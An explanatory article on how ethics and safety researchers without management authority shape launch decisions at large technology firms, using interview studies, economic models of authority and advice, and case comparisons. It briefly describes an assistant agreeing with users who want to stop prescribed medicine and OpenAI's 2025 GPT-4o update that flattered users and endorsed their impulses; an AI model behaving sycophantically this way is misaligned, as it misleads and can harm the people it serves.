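# How ethics and safety researchers without management authority influence product launches at large technology firms

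## Who decides on a launch, and where researchers stand

Large technology firms employ researchers to look for ethical and safety problems in their products, but these researchers usually cannot decide what happens to those products. Suppose a researcher is testing an assistant that will go into the company's messaging app in three weeks. In long conversations, the assistant starts to agree with users who say they want to stop taking prescribed medicine. The researcher can reproduce the behaviour, thinks it will hurt people, and writes it up. But the release date is already in the marketing calendar. The researcher does not manage the assistant or anyone building it, and no company rule requires anyone to delay the launch.

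What the researcher can do next depends on who makes each decision. A launch here means the release of a product, feature or AI model to users, including limited tests on real users. The product team is the engineers, designers and managers who build the product, and the firm judges them on releasing it and making it grow. A product manager sets the team's priorities and schedule, often without being the engineers' line manager. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it, whoever has the right. For example, a researcher whose advice the product manager always takes has real authority but no formal authority.

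### A launch, step by step

*Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an older account of Google's practice by its engineers, defines a launch as any new code that changes an application in a way outsiders can see. By that definition, Google sometimes made 70 launches a week. That is too many to study in any depth for ethical problems, so most of what follows applies to the few that somebody has marked as large or risky.

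A launch starts with targets set by executives, which the product manager turns into a list of features and a date. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews from February to July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Interviewees said that product teams plan two weeks to three months ahead and that ethics work is repeatedly postponed when it is missing from the team's goals. Researchers in the product or engineering organisation can see the plans at this stage and argue about them, while those in a separate group have to find out what is coming, mostly through people they know.

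Engineers then build the product, under engineering managers who assign the work. The choices they make at this stage, such as which data to train on, are hard to undo. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that in the vast majority of cases product teams think about responsible AI at the very end. This person had adapted by focusing on fixes that a team can still make at that point, and spent less time recommending things like new data collection. The researcher with three weeks left is in the same position. The team can still add a filter or change the model's instructions, but it probably can't retrain the model.

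The firm then tests the product on users. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The product team usually chooses the measures used to judge the result, though researchers can sometimes add one. At one company in the 2023 interviews, the ethics team had built a fairness measure into the A/B testing platform, but a team member said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Some users already have the product at this stage, so a researcher who waits until the official release date to object does so after the first launch.

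A review is a required check before launch, for example for privacy, security or AI risk. Ahlawat and colleagues found that where ethics work was well established, products went through several checkpoints with named people approving each stage, especially if legal and policy teams had flagged the products as high-risk. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release and let changes that would take longer wait for a later version. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes such a review for higher-risk uses of AI and for generative AI releases, including every flagship model added to the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Some reviewers can impose a hold, which stops a launch until the team meets a condition or a named superior issues an override, a decision to go ahead anyway. A researcher may be the reviewer, supply evidence to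 the reviewer, or have no part in the review.

Google's reliability engineers ran a launch review that worked. From 2004, a small team of launch coordination engineers audited products and signed off on launches they judged safe, meaning that the service would stay up. Using a checklist, about five of them handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, by their own estimate. Every question on the list had to be justified, ideally by an earlier launch disaster, and at one time a new question needed a vice president's approval. The engineers had good reason to limit the list, since colleagues sidestep a process they find too burdensome. But a checklist based on past disasters doesn't cover harms nobody has seen before, which are often what ethics and safety researchers raise.

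*Creating a Production Launch Plan* (Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito, 2019), a guide to Google's methods, recommends giving each launch plan one accountable owner and recording who made which decision and why. It acknowledges that a committed date sometimes forces a launch despite significant problems with the product or the infrastructure. It also advises teams to identify the point of no return, which can come well before the release, for instance when the press publishes the announcement. For a researcher with three weeks to go, the announcement date may therefore matter more than the launch date.

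Companies rarely describe one of these decisions from the inside. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an exception. It concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. Before release the update went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions, which generally looked good.
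- Safety tests with the power to block a launch, which mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- Hands-on sessions with in-house experts, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- An A/B test, in which the users seemed to like it.

OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its deployment process, which also had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the experts' unease against the good numbers and launched. It later said this was the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative signals block future launches.

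The testers had complained about tone and style, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so managers did not overrule a clear warning. Still, the decision shows that OpenAI treated the numbers as a reason to launch and did not consider a specialist's judgement without numbers a sufficient reason to wait. OpenAI did not name the person who decided.

For the gravest risks, AI developers set out who decides in a safety framework, a published set of rules that also specifies which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. That committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Researchers' findings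 are used as evidence in this procedure, but the formal authority to act on them belongs to people two or three levels above the researchers.

The last step is the release itself, which usually happens in stages. Warner and colleagues describe opening a product to 1% of users, then 2%, 5% and 10%, with a pause or a rollback if anything goes wrong. This gives researchers a second chance to influence the launch, with better evidence from real use and a smaller request. Asking a product manager to stay at 5% for another week is much easier than asking for a cancellation. But the stages have to last long enough for problems to show. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. The problem was plain by Sunday, and the rollback, which started on Monday, took about 24 hours. A developer that lets users download a model's weights cannot roll back a release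 this way, because it cannot recall the copies.

### Reporting lines

In a typical large firm, product managers and engineers report up separate chains that lead to the same executive, who runs the whole product area and is responsible for its results. Researchers often report up a third chain, to a head of research. If a researcher and a product manager disagree, the lowest-ranking manager they share may therefore be the chief executive or someone one level below. Escalation, which means taking a disagreement to someone higher in the hierarchy, then has to go through several levels of management to reach a person with very little time for it.

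Firms vary a good deal in where they place ethics teams. Some of the teams in the 2023 interviews sat inside product or engineering groups, where they could see plans early. Others were not attached to a particular group. One interviewee's team had its own product managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product", so its members had to find product teams willing to work with them.

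Senior rank does not give researchers authority over a launch either. Many technology firms promote specialists on a ladder parallel to the managers' ladder, so a senior scientist can match a director in grade and pay without managing anyone. Firms award that grade for research quality. It gets the scientist into meetings and probably gets emails answered, but it carries no authority over a product. A product manager several grades lower still sets the schedule.

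There is a case for letting product managers decide, since somebody has to weigh a risk against usefulness, cost and delay, and they answer for all of these. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as providers of information and did not want the final say. One applied scientist was frustrated by teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought it right that product managers decide. The same scientist had joined the preparations for a high-priority launch three months before the date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. Leaving the decision to product managers is defensible if they consider the researchers' findings, but on that launch somebody had ruled this out in advance.

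### How the jobs arose

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of AI principles. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, cite a count of 84. Meanwhile, outsiders were testing products. The best-known case is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial facial recognition by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which also recorded how the audited companies responded. Firms began hiring people to put the principles into practice. Moss and Metcalf, in *Ethics Owners*, describe this task as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices", and report that some colleagues saw the people doing it as a compliance function or even an annoyance.

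Rakova and colleagues give the best early account of the work. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations, recruiting through earlier participants' recommendations. They excluded anyone whose role was solely research, so the study covers people already close to products (six were product managers) and may well make researchers further away seem better placed than they are. Even so, 14 of the 26 worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did the work on top of their official jobs.

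The study groups the practices people described into prevalent ones, which came up most often, emerging ones, which existed but were less common, and aspirational ones, which people wanted in an ideal future. The prevalent pattern was reactive. Organisations acted when the press or a regulator pushed them, and otherwise nobody in particular was accountable. Several interviewees said colleagues heard their concerns because of the interviewees' own seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said, "More senior people are making the decisions." Emerging practices included internal review boards and routes for escalating an issue to management. Most interviewees hoped for a required review before the release of new features, which the study still classed as aspirational, although it is an ordinary step in the launch process above.

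Rakova and colleagues warn that some emerging practices lead away from the hoped-for state, such as when a firm adds formal processes but keeps incentives that discourage people from raising problems. The three groups are therefore not stages of growth. When they presented early findings at a machine learning conference workshop, several of the 13 discussion groups asked for the power to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration.

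Organisational sociologists call the underlying problem decoupling, a gap between a firm's stated policies and what its teams do. According to the theory, a firm adopts a policy and appoints people to look after it because outside pressure makes the policy necessary for the firm's reputation, but leaves the daily work unchanged because acting on the policy would slow the firm down. This can happen without anyone lying, since staff in a large firm where no one measures outcomes may sincerely believe that the policy works.

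By 2023 some companies had the required reviews that people in 2019 had hoped for, but Ahlawat and colleagues still found a significant disconnect between the ethics teams' practices and changes in products. The two studies drew on different companies, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but they suggest that adding a review step isn't enough to close this gap. The people interviewed in 2023 had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement requires little from the product team, while fixes compete with its other goals.

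The newest version of the job is on the safety teams of AI developers, where the product is the model itself and researchers test it for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Safety frameworks give those tests a formal place in the launch decision, which the ethics teams of 2019 mostly lacked. The safety teams' reporting lines keep changing. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would now report to a vice president of research and safety, a new post. A month later OpenAI denied a newspaper report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Separate leads now handle biological and cyber risk, and the company told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that they report to its head of safety. The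 written procedure has been more stable than the reporting lines. In May OpenAI (2026) had described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

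## Influence through knowing more than the decision maker

An executive may follow a researcher's recommendation, even when free to ignore it, because the researcher knows more about the problem. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard economic model of this situation and is the source of the distinction between formal and real authority used above. In the model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but tends not to if the subordinate is much better informed and the two have similar enough goals.

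### The model

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look alike at first, and some would turn out badly, so someone who has learned nothing prefers to do nothing, which yields zero. Both then investigate. The superior has a chance E of learning what every project would yield, and the subordinate has a chance e. Anyone who fails learns nothing. The subordinate recommends a project, and the superior decides.

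The superior's favourite project would earn the superior a profit B. The subordinate's favourite would bring the subordinate a private benefit b, such as better career prospects or, for a safety researcher, a product that hurts fewer people. Two numbers between 0 and 1 measure how close their aims are. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the superior can expect a fraction α of B. If the superior's favourite goes ahead, the subordinate can expect a fraction β of b. At 1 they want the same thing. Investigating costs the superior g_P(E) and the subordinate g_A(e), and both costs rise ever more steeply with effort. The payoffs are:

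Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The first term in each line covers the case where the superior is informed and picks their own favourite. The second term covers the case where only the subordinate is informed. The superior then approves the subordinate's recommendation, because αB is better than nothing. The subordinate has real authority in this case, which occurs with probability (1 − E)e.

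Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of finding out what is wrong with a product. If the executive's chance is 30%, the researcher effectively decides 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). If the executive's chance rises to 80%, that falls to 16% (0.2 × 0.8), even though the researcher is as expert as before. Losing real authority in this way need not hurt the researcher, because if the executive has learned the same facts and wants the same fix, the fix happens anyway.

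But expertise can't make up for opposed aims. Aghion and Tirole assume that the two parties' interests overlap at least partly (α > 0). If the executive believes that following the researcher's recommendation would leave the firm worse off than ignoring the problem, they have no reason to approve it.

### When supervision discourages work, and when it helps

Each person investigates until the burden of slightly more effort equals its benefit. For the subordinate, that means (1 − E)b = g_A′(e), where g_A′ is the added burden of slightly more effort. As E rises, the left side shrinks and so does the subordinate's effort, because the superior will more often make the subordinate's work redundant. The example above ignored this by holding e at 0.8. If the burden rises with the square of effort, a researcher who chose 0.8 under the relaxed executive would choose about 0.23 under the attentive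 one, and real authority would fall to about 0.05 instead of 0.16.

The superior's condition is (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E), so superiors look harder when the stakes are high, when aims diverge and when the subordinate puts in little effort. The stakes are highest in a flagship launch. Subordinates in the model also have a reason to keep early leads to themselves, because sharing one makes it easier for the superior to investigate, and the subordinate gains from this only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, a researcher gains from sharing only if the executive's preferred plan gives the researcher more than 80% of what they want. Where aims differ more than that, executives should expect to hear about problems late.

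*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested a version of the model in the laboratory, with participants playing for money. The model's main directional predictions held. But the people in control investigated more than was worthwhile, and between 30% and 50% of subordinates, depending on the set-up, made no effort at all, even though a small effort cost almost nothing. People in control also handed over the decision only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. If firms work like this, researchers have even less real authority than the model implies. People who take safety jobs probably care more about the outcome than laboratory participants do about an abstract project, so fewer of them may give up. Fehr and colleagues conclude that it matters whom a firm puts into positions without authority, since only a minority lost motivation.

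A superior's involvement can also motivate subordinates. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) changed the model so that the subordinate looks for an idea and the superior then investigates whether it is good. Their example is Apple, where Steve Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Designers there often described his interference as motivating. He caught flaws they had missed and wanted beautiful products as much as they did.

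In Orzach and Quist's model, the effect of a superior's closer involvement depends on the total value, to the subordinate, of all the ideas an informed superior would reject. If that total is negative, the superior is mostly saving the subordinate from bad ideas, and closer involvement increases the subordinate's effort. If it is positive, involvement reduces effort. A product manager who reads a researcher's draft closely and rejects the weak tests is therefore helping the researcher, while one who rejects the strong tests because they threaten the launch date is what Orzach and Quist call a micromanager.

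### Which of the conditions hold at a launch

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the right to decide. Most of these conditions are common at large technology firms, but they often favour the product team.

The clearest case is an overloaded executive, who is responsible for dozens of products, can't study each one, and approves most of what comes up. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when superiors are somewhat overloaded, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. But what comes up is usually the product team's plan to launch, so overload gives the product team real authority. The researcher gains influence only if the executive also sees the researcher's finding. A product manager works on this one product every day, so the researcher has an advantage only on what the product manager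 lacks the time or skill to test, such as how an assistant behaves forty messages into a conversation about medication.

Urgency works against researchers more directly. In the model, a superior who receives a proposal can keep checking it, but each week of checking loses a week of profit, and a better product will arrive on a known date. The closer that date, the sooner the superior stops checking and approves. This helps whoever is proposing to go ahead, while a researcher who wants a delay is asking the superior to accept those losses. Aghion and Tirole also conjecture, without working it out formally, that a late proposal may arouse suspicion, because a subordinate whose plan suits the superior has no reason to hold it back. A researcher who objects three weeks before a launch could meet this suspicion even if nobody had mentioned the product to them until a week earlier.

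Superiors can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters, so as not to discourage initiative. This gives researchers real authority over things like the design of a test or the wording of a warning, but little over a big launch. Superiors can also abandon this restraint, a problem George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy took up in later work on revocable authority.

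Having several superiors is more promising. If they share the profits equally, each may leave the investigating to the others, although Aghion and Tirole show that the group can end up better informed when investigating takes any one person a great deal of effort. If their aims differ, one of them is more likely to use a veto, or the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. When a launch needs approval from legal, security and policy executives, a researcher can try to convince any of them, and one may have an independent reason to worry. The product team can look for allies among the same executives.

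The last condition is good performance measurement. A superior who can pay a subordinate for measurable results has less need to check the subordinate's proposals. The product team's results show up in usage figures within days, but harm that a researcher prevented doesn't show up anywhere.

The same model helps explain why researchers rarely get formal authority over launches. Superiors delegate decisions when the outcome matters little to them or when they trust the subordinate to decide as they would. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms have traditionally kept decisions about their image and strategy at the centre, and a major launch affects both.

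### The product team as a rival adviser

The model fits launches badly in one important respect. It has only one subordinate, while an executive deciding on a launch hears, or could hear, from two informed parties with opposite incentives. The product team knows the product at least as well as the researcher, and the firm judges the team on shipping. If the researcher reports that the assistant encourages people to stop their medication, the team can answer that the test conversations were unrealistic or that a filter already catches the problem. An executive who can't check either claim has to choose whom to believe. The default is different too. In the model, an uninformed superior who gets no recommendation does nothing, while a scheduled launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

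Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker with two advisers who both know the truth and have known biases. They start from a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel with a single adviser, in which even a small bias can greatly limit what the adviser can credibly convey. Suppose the right delay for a launch is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to ten weeks. The researcher knows the right figure but would always like one week more than the executive would. The executive knows this and discounts the advice, which gives the researcher a reason to exaggerate, and so on. The researcher can credibly convey only whether the right delay is below or above three weeks. The executive then orders a delay of 1.5 or 6.5 weeks. (If the right delay is exactly three weeks, the researcher would like four, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to lie.) If the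 researcher wanted 2.5 extra weeks or more, the executive could learn nothing from the advice.

In this model, consulting another adviser with a bias in the same direction doesn't help, but consulting one with the opposite bias always does, unless both advisers are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that the decision maker may be able to learn the whole truth by letting the advisers rebut each other.

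A hostile product team isn't necessarily bad for a researcher if the executive hears the two sides argue. A meeting where the team has to answer the researcher's finding may achieve more than a memo signed by five more researchers. However, the result for like-minded advisers assumes that they all know the same things, and real colleagues often don't. The warning about extremists also applies more generally, because an executive learns nothing from the objections of someone who objects to every launch, or from the assurances of a team that has never found a problem worth a delay.

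All this concerns claims that the executive can't verify. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can check it instantly and at no cost, and soft if it is only a suggestion. A transcript with instructions for reproducing it comes close to hard information, while a tester's remark that a model feels slightly off is soft. Hard information gives even an uninformed superior some power. If one of the options would do the firm serious damage, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that the proposal isn't that option. An executive could ask a product team for the same kind of evidence.

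### Credibility and false alarms

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate either knows the truth or admits to knowing nothing. Real researchers make mistakes, so an executive also has to judge how likely a warning is to be right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged release has a serious flaw is the number of seriously flawed releases researchers flag divided by the total number they flag.

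In this invented example, 100 of 2,000 releases (5%) have a serious flaw and 1,900 are sound. Two researchers each flag 90% of the flawed releases, but one also flags 20% of the sound ones, while the other flags only 5%. A third researcher, who needs stronger evidence before flagging a release, flags 60% of the flawed releases and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Flags 20% of sound releases | Flags 5% of sound releases | Stricter researcher |
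|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed releases flagged | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Sound releases flagged | 380 | 95 | 38 |
| Chance that a flag means a flaw | 19% | 49% | 61% |
| Flaws missed | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The first two researchers are equally good at finding flaws, but a flag from the one who raises fewer false alarms is two and a half times as likely to be right. Catching more flaws would barely make the other researcher's flags more reliable. Even if that researcher caught all 100 flaws, only 21% of their flags would be right, because sound releases are so much more common than flawed ones.

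How much this matters depends on the stakes. If a delay would let the team fix the flaw, it is worthwhile when the harm is more than about five times the cost of the delay at a 19% chance of a flaw, or about twice the cost at a 49% chance. A warning about something catastrophic can therefore deserve action even when it comes from a researcher who is usually wrong. For the same reason, the stricter researcher is not obviously better. An executive would find that researcher's flags more convincing, but 40 flawed releases would go out without a warning.

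Software engineers know this problem from programs that scan code for likely errors and warn the developer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get developers to use one such program, FindBugs. In one attempt in 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%. Google later posted the warnings as comments during code review but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the program.

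Google then required any check that stops developers from building their code to produce no false alarms. A check that only adds a comment may be wrong up to 10% of the time, a limit that one of the engineers picked "somewhat arbitrarily" and that seems to suit developers. A researcher who wants to stop a launch can likewise expect people to demand more certainty than they would for a comment, although no researcher can offer an error rate of zero.

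Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing useful about it, even when the fault is real and the developer didn't understand the message. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper on code-checking rules at Amazon, explains that companies judge warnings by whether people act on them because nobody knows how many faults industrial code contains. Executives are in much the same position when they judge researchers' findings, so a correct finding that nobody can understand or act on may damage a researcher's reputation as much as a wrong one. Timing also matters. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that prompt warnings during code review were important for getting faults fixed.

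People sometimes keep listening despite a low hit rate. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rely on outsiders to report security holes. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they recently received reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirmed around 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities. That is lower than the 19% in the example above, but the author considers the quality high and says worthless reports are no longer a problem. Many of the other reports identify ordinary bugs, so they are still worth reading. The comparison with launches is loose, since maintainers can check a report without delaying a product.

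A researcher's first few objections can strongly affect how much an executive trusts later ones, because the executive doesn't know the researcher's false-alarm rate at first and has to infer it from experience. Suppose the executive thinks it equally likely that a new researcher wrongly flags 5% or 20% of sound releases. The researcher flags one release, it launches anyway, and it turns out to be fine. By Bayes' rule, the executive should now be 80% sure that the researcher's rate is 20%. It would take about eight sound releases without a flag to return to even odds.

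Experience also gives executives poor evidence of whether researchers' warnings were right. If a team delays a launch and fixes the flaw, nobody sees the harm, so a correct warning can look unnecessary. If the team launches anyway, the harm may be slow or hard to trace to the product. Researchers can partly address this by recording their predictions in advance, such as how many conversations in a 1% rollout will contain bad medical advice. The executive could then compare the prediction with the result within days, whether or not the researcher had won the argument.

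## Working with product teams

Most of a researcher's requests go to an engineer or a product manager and never reach an executive. The engineer or manager can agree, put the request off or not answer. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how people in this position get anything done. It draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Of the 25, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). Their employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff.

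Most interviewees found product teams friendly. One who had held such jobs at several companies said that everyone claimed to be happy to help. Problems came later, when the teams had to act on a recommendation. Ali and colleagues call the interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because no rule required anyone to adopt the practices they promoted, and they had to win over one team after another.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The study is therefore better evidence of how product teams set recommendations aside than of how often they do it.

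### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Of the three barriers Ali and colleagues describe, launch schedules are the most direct. Executives set dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers control the time and money that an ethical fix would need. A former employee of a large company said nobody there opposed her suggestions, but teams would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still working out the idea, but more often teams came to them after training the model. One interviewee thought early contact would remove most of the anger about late objections, and wondered why teams still came to ethics review so late.

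Metric targets are another barrier. Firms give product teams a main target, often called a North Star metric, such as revenue or monthly users. Some teams assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate or cost them revenue. An interviewee in trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of a product, often heard this concern but had not seen the work degrade models in practice. At a company that depended on user engagement, an intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. During his internship he saw no evidence strong enough to show this, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Engineers who wanted to help asked whether to aim for a fairness score of 80% or 85%, but often there was no agreed answer.

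The third barrier is frequent reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had already tried. A reorganisation probably weakens a researcher's influence more than a product manager's, because the product manager's authority comes with the job while the researcher depends on particular people. A new manager doesn't know whether the researcher's past warnings were right, so the researcher has to earn trust again.

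### Getting a team to cooperate

Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews give more detail on the daily work. Their 26 interviewees included ten product or project managers, nine engineers and four researchers, all in the United States. Half worked at three social media companies and half at five companies that mainly sell to businesses. Ahlawat and colleagues left out legal staff, policy staff and people who only do research, so the interviewees had unusually close contact with products.

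Even so, 16 of the 26 said they had to build informal relationships to learn what product teams were planning. An applied researcher on a new team relied on "folk knowledge" to work out which systems the team could audit and which had to wait for better data or a gap in the schedule. Others ran workshops on fairness measures or on well-known failures at other firms. The workshops sometimes led to productive projects but took time away from finding and fixing problems.

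Some of this is ordinary office politics. Before presenting results, the trust and safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended. Another interviewee needed engineers' help but had to limit her messages to them.

People also have to agree on what the problem is. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all held before June 2023. Engineers on the practitioners' teams tended to judge fairness by a model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought about what customers would notice. One product manager turned some regular team meetings into joint evaluations. The team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives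 for each use, and the product side set a fairness requirement for each step of the engineers' work. This takes persistence. When one designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the last one had already given them the answer.

When ethics workers rely on goodwill, their help goes disproportionately to teams that already pay attention to ethics, and those teams probably don't make the worst products. The product teams willing to work with Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Ali and colleagues' interviewees likewise worked closely with people who cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. Ali told Stanford HAI that an ethics worker who approaches product teams as an equal "can simply be ignored".

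To depend less on goodwill, some ethics teams assigned a contact person to each product team, signed working agreements or set joint performance targets. Joint targets are the strongest of these because they give the product team its own reason to do the work. Ethics teams also chose projects with wide reach, such as work on a model whose output feeds many other systems, or made quick fixes in minor products to show what they could do.

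Negotiation can still leave the main problem unsolved. On one generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team kept that functionality because it saw it as a selling point, but accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. The researchers got the changes they wanted where the product team had less to lose, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

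### Doing the dull work

The most careful comparison of how advisers win cooperation comes from university laboratories. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) followed two groups of safety staff at a large American university for two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The groups had similar qualifications and the same formal mandate, and each could choose which tasks to delegate. Huising compared them in 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so both groups dealt with the same scientists.

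The biosafety officers did the expert work of reading research protocols, assigning risk levels, running training and inspecting each laboratory once a year. Contractors, maintenance staff and the laboratories handled waste and equipment. The health physicists did everything, including collecting waste, wiping floors and sinks for samples and calibrating Geiger counters, which took them into each laboratory two or three times a month.

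These visits taught the health physicists things that weren't in the protocols. One with 40 years' experience paid more attention to laboratories where people looked tense, because a group close to publishing makes mistakes. The visits also gave them chances to do favours. At a meeting about moving several biology laboratories, the department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire outside technicians and consultants for its chemical and biological materials. The health physicist then promised that his group would check, pack and move the radioactive materials if the scientists stopped using them two days before. A faculty member thanked him and became noticeably more supportive of his work. By contrast, a biosafety officer spent 90 minutes explaining the requirements to the manager of a new institute, who left with 19 things to do and no written instructions.

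The scientists weren't fond of the health physicists or the biosafety officers, and some called the health physicists a "nuisance" or worse. But they grumbled about the health physicists among themselves and took their complaints about the biosafety officers to managers. The managers already wanted to standardise safety work, and the complaints gave them an opportunity. They made the biosafety officers write down their procedures and took away much of the officers' control over their own work, while the health physicists kept control of theirs.

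A researcher at a technology firm might do the equivalent of collecting waste by repairing a broken test, cleaning a dataset or writing a filter instead of recommending one. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas and that the hard part is getting them into Gemini, the company's main AI model. He said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

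The comparison has limits. Both of Huising's groups had formal authority, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose access to its materials. A researcher without such authority may get only gratitude in return for favours. Neither group had caused regulatory trouble in decades, so the study shows which group kept the scientists' cooperation but gives little evidence about which prevented more accidents. Getting along so well can also leave problems unrecorded. One health physicist explained that if you fix a problem inside the laboratory, nobody complains and "there is no record". An unrecorded fix is fine for a coffee cup in a laboratory bin, but if a researcher quietly fixes a serious flaw in a product, the next team may repeat it.

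### From favours to required reviews

Ahlawat and colleagues found that some release reviews were voluntary at first, and ethics staff went "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The voluntary period gave the staff time to learn how to run a review and the teams time to get used to it. Leaders later made the reviews compulsory. The relationships ethics staff had built with product teams helped prepare for this change, but the staff couldn't have imposed it themselves. At one company, the responsible AI review became another routine step before release, alongside privacy, accessibility and security.

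A quicker route is to use a requirement that already exists. A data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study had written checklists to help product teams spot racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. Its privacy team already had a ten-question assessment that every product team had to complete before launch. The data scientist made allies on the privacy team and added some questions about fairness to the assessment, so nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them. People from other teams then began contacting the data scientist, wanting to work on fairness too.

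Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking. Only four of their 23 participants described using privacy procedures this way, and all four worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, where such procedures are likely to be well established. The data scientist doubted the arrangement would last and wanted the company's leaders to fund fairness work properly. Privacy and fairness are also different problems, since a product can handle personal data correctly and still work much worse for some groups than for others.

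Filling in a form also doesn't oblige anyone to change the product. Ali favours formal review early in development but warns that teams might tick the boxes for steps they are willing to take and skip the questions that need thought. Similar problems arise in red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who work on generative AI, including red teamers, content moderators and product managers. They report that resistance and inertia inside organisations affect how well red teaming works.

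*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The older studies often describe individuals improvising, while those since 2023 more often report dedicated jobs, established testing procedures and compulsory checklists. Yet more than 120 of the 161 mention that companies give this work less priority than the rest of AI development. That count combines old and new studies, so it doesn't show whether the priority has risen. There is good evidence that these practices have spread, but much less that they make products safer, because most of the studies (106) relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

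### One fairness measure, from trial to test platform

Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described a similar path for turning a measure built for one product into a company-wide tool. The account below combines examples from different companies.

1. The ethics team chooses something it can measure. Academic fairness measures often require data on users' race or sex, which companies may not have. One social media team instead measured how much the experience of individual users differed overall. Others divided users by language, region or postcode.
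2. It tries the measure on one product, with a team that has agreed to cooperate, and checks that the results are useful.
3. It makes the results readable. A global company can have hundreds of subgroups of users, too many for an engineer to compare at a glance, so one team looked for summary figures, such as how much a model's performance varied between groups.
4. It packages the code for reuse and helps other product teams apply it to their own products.
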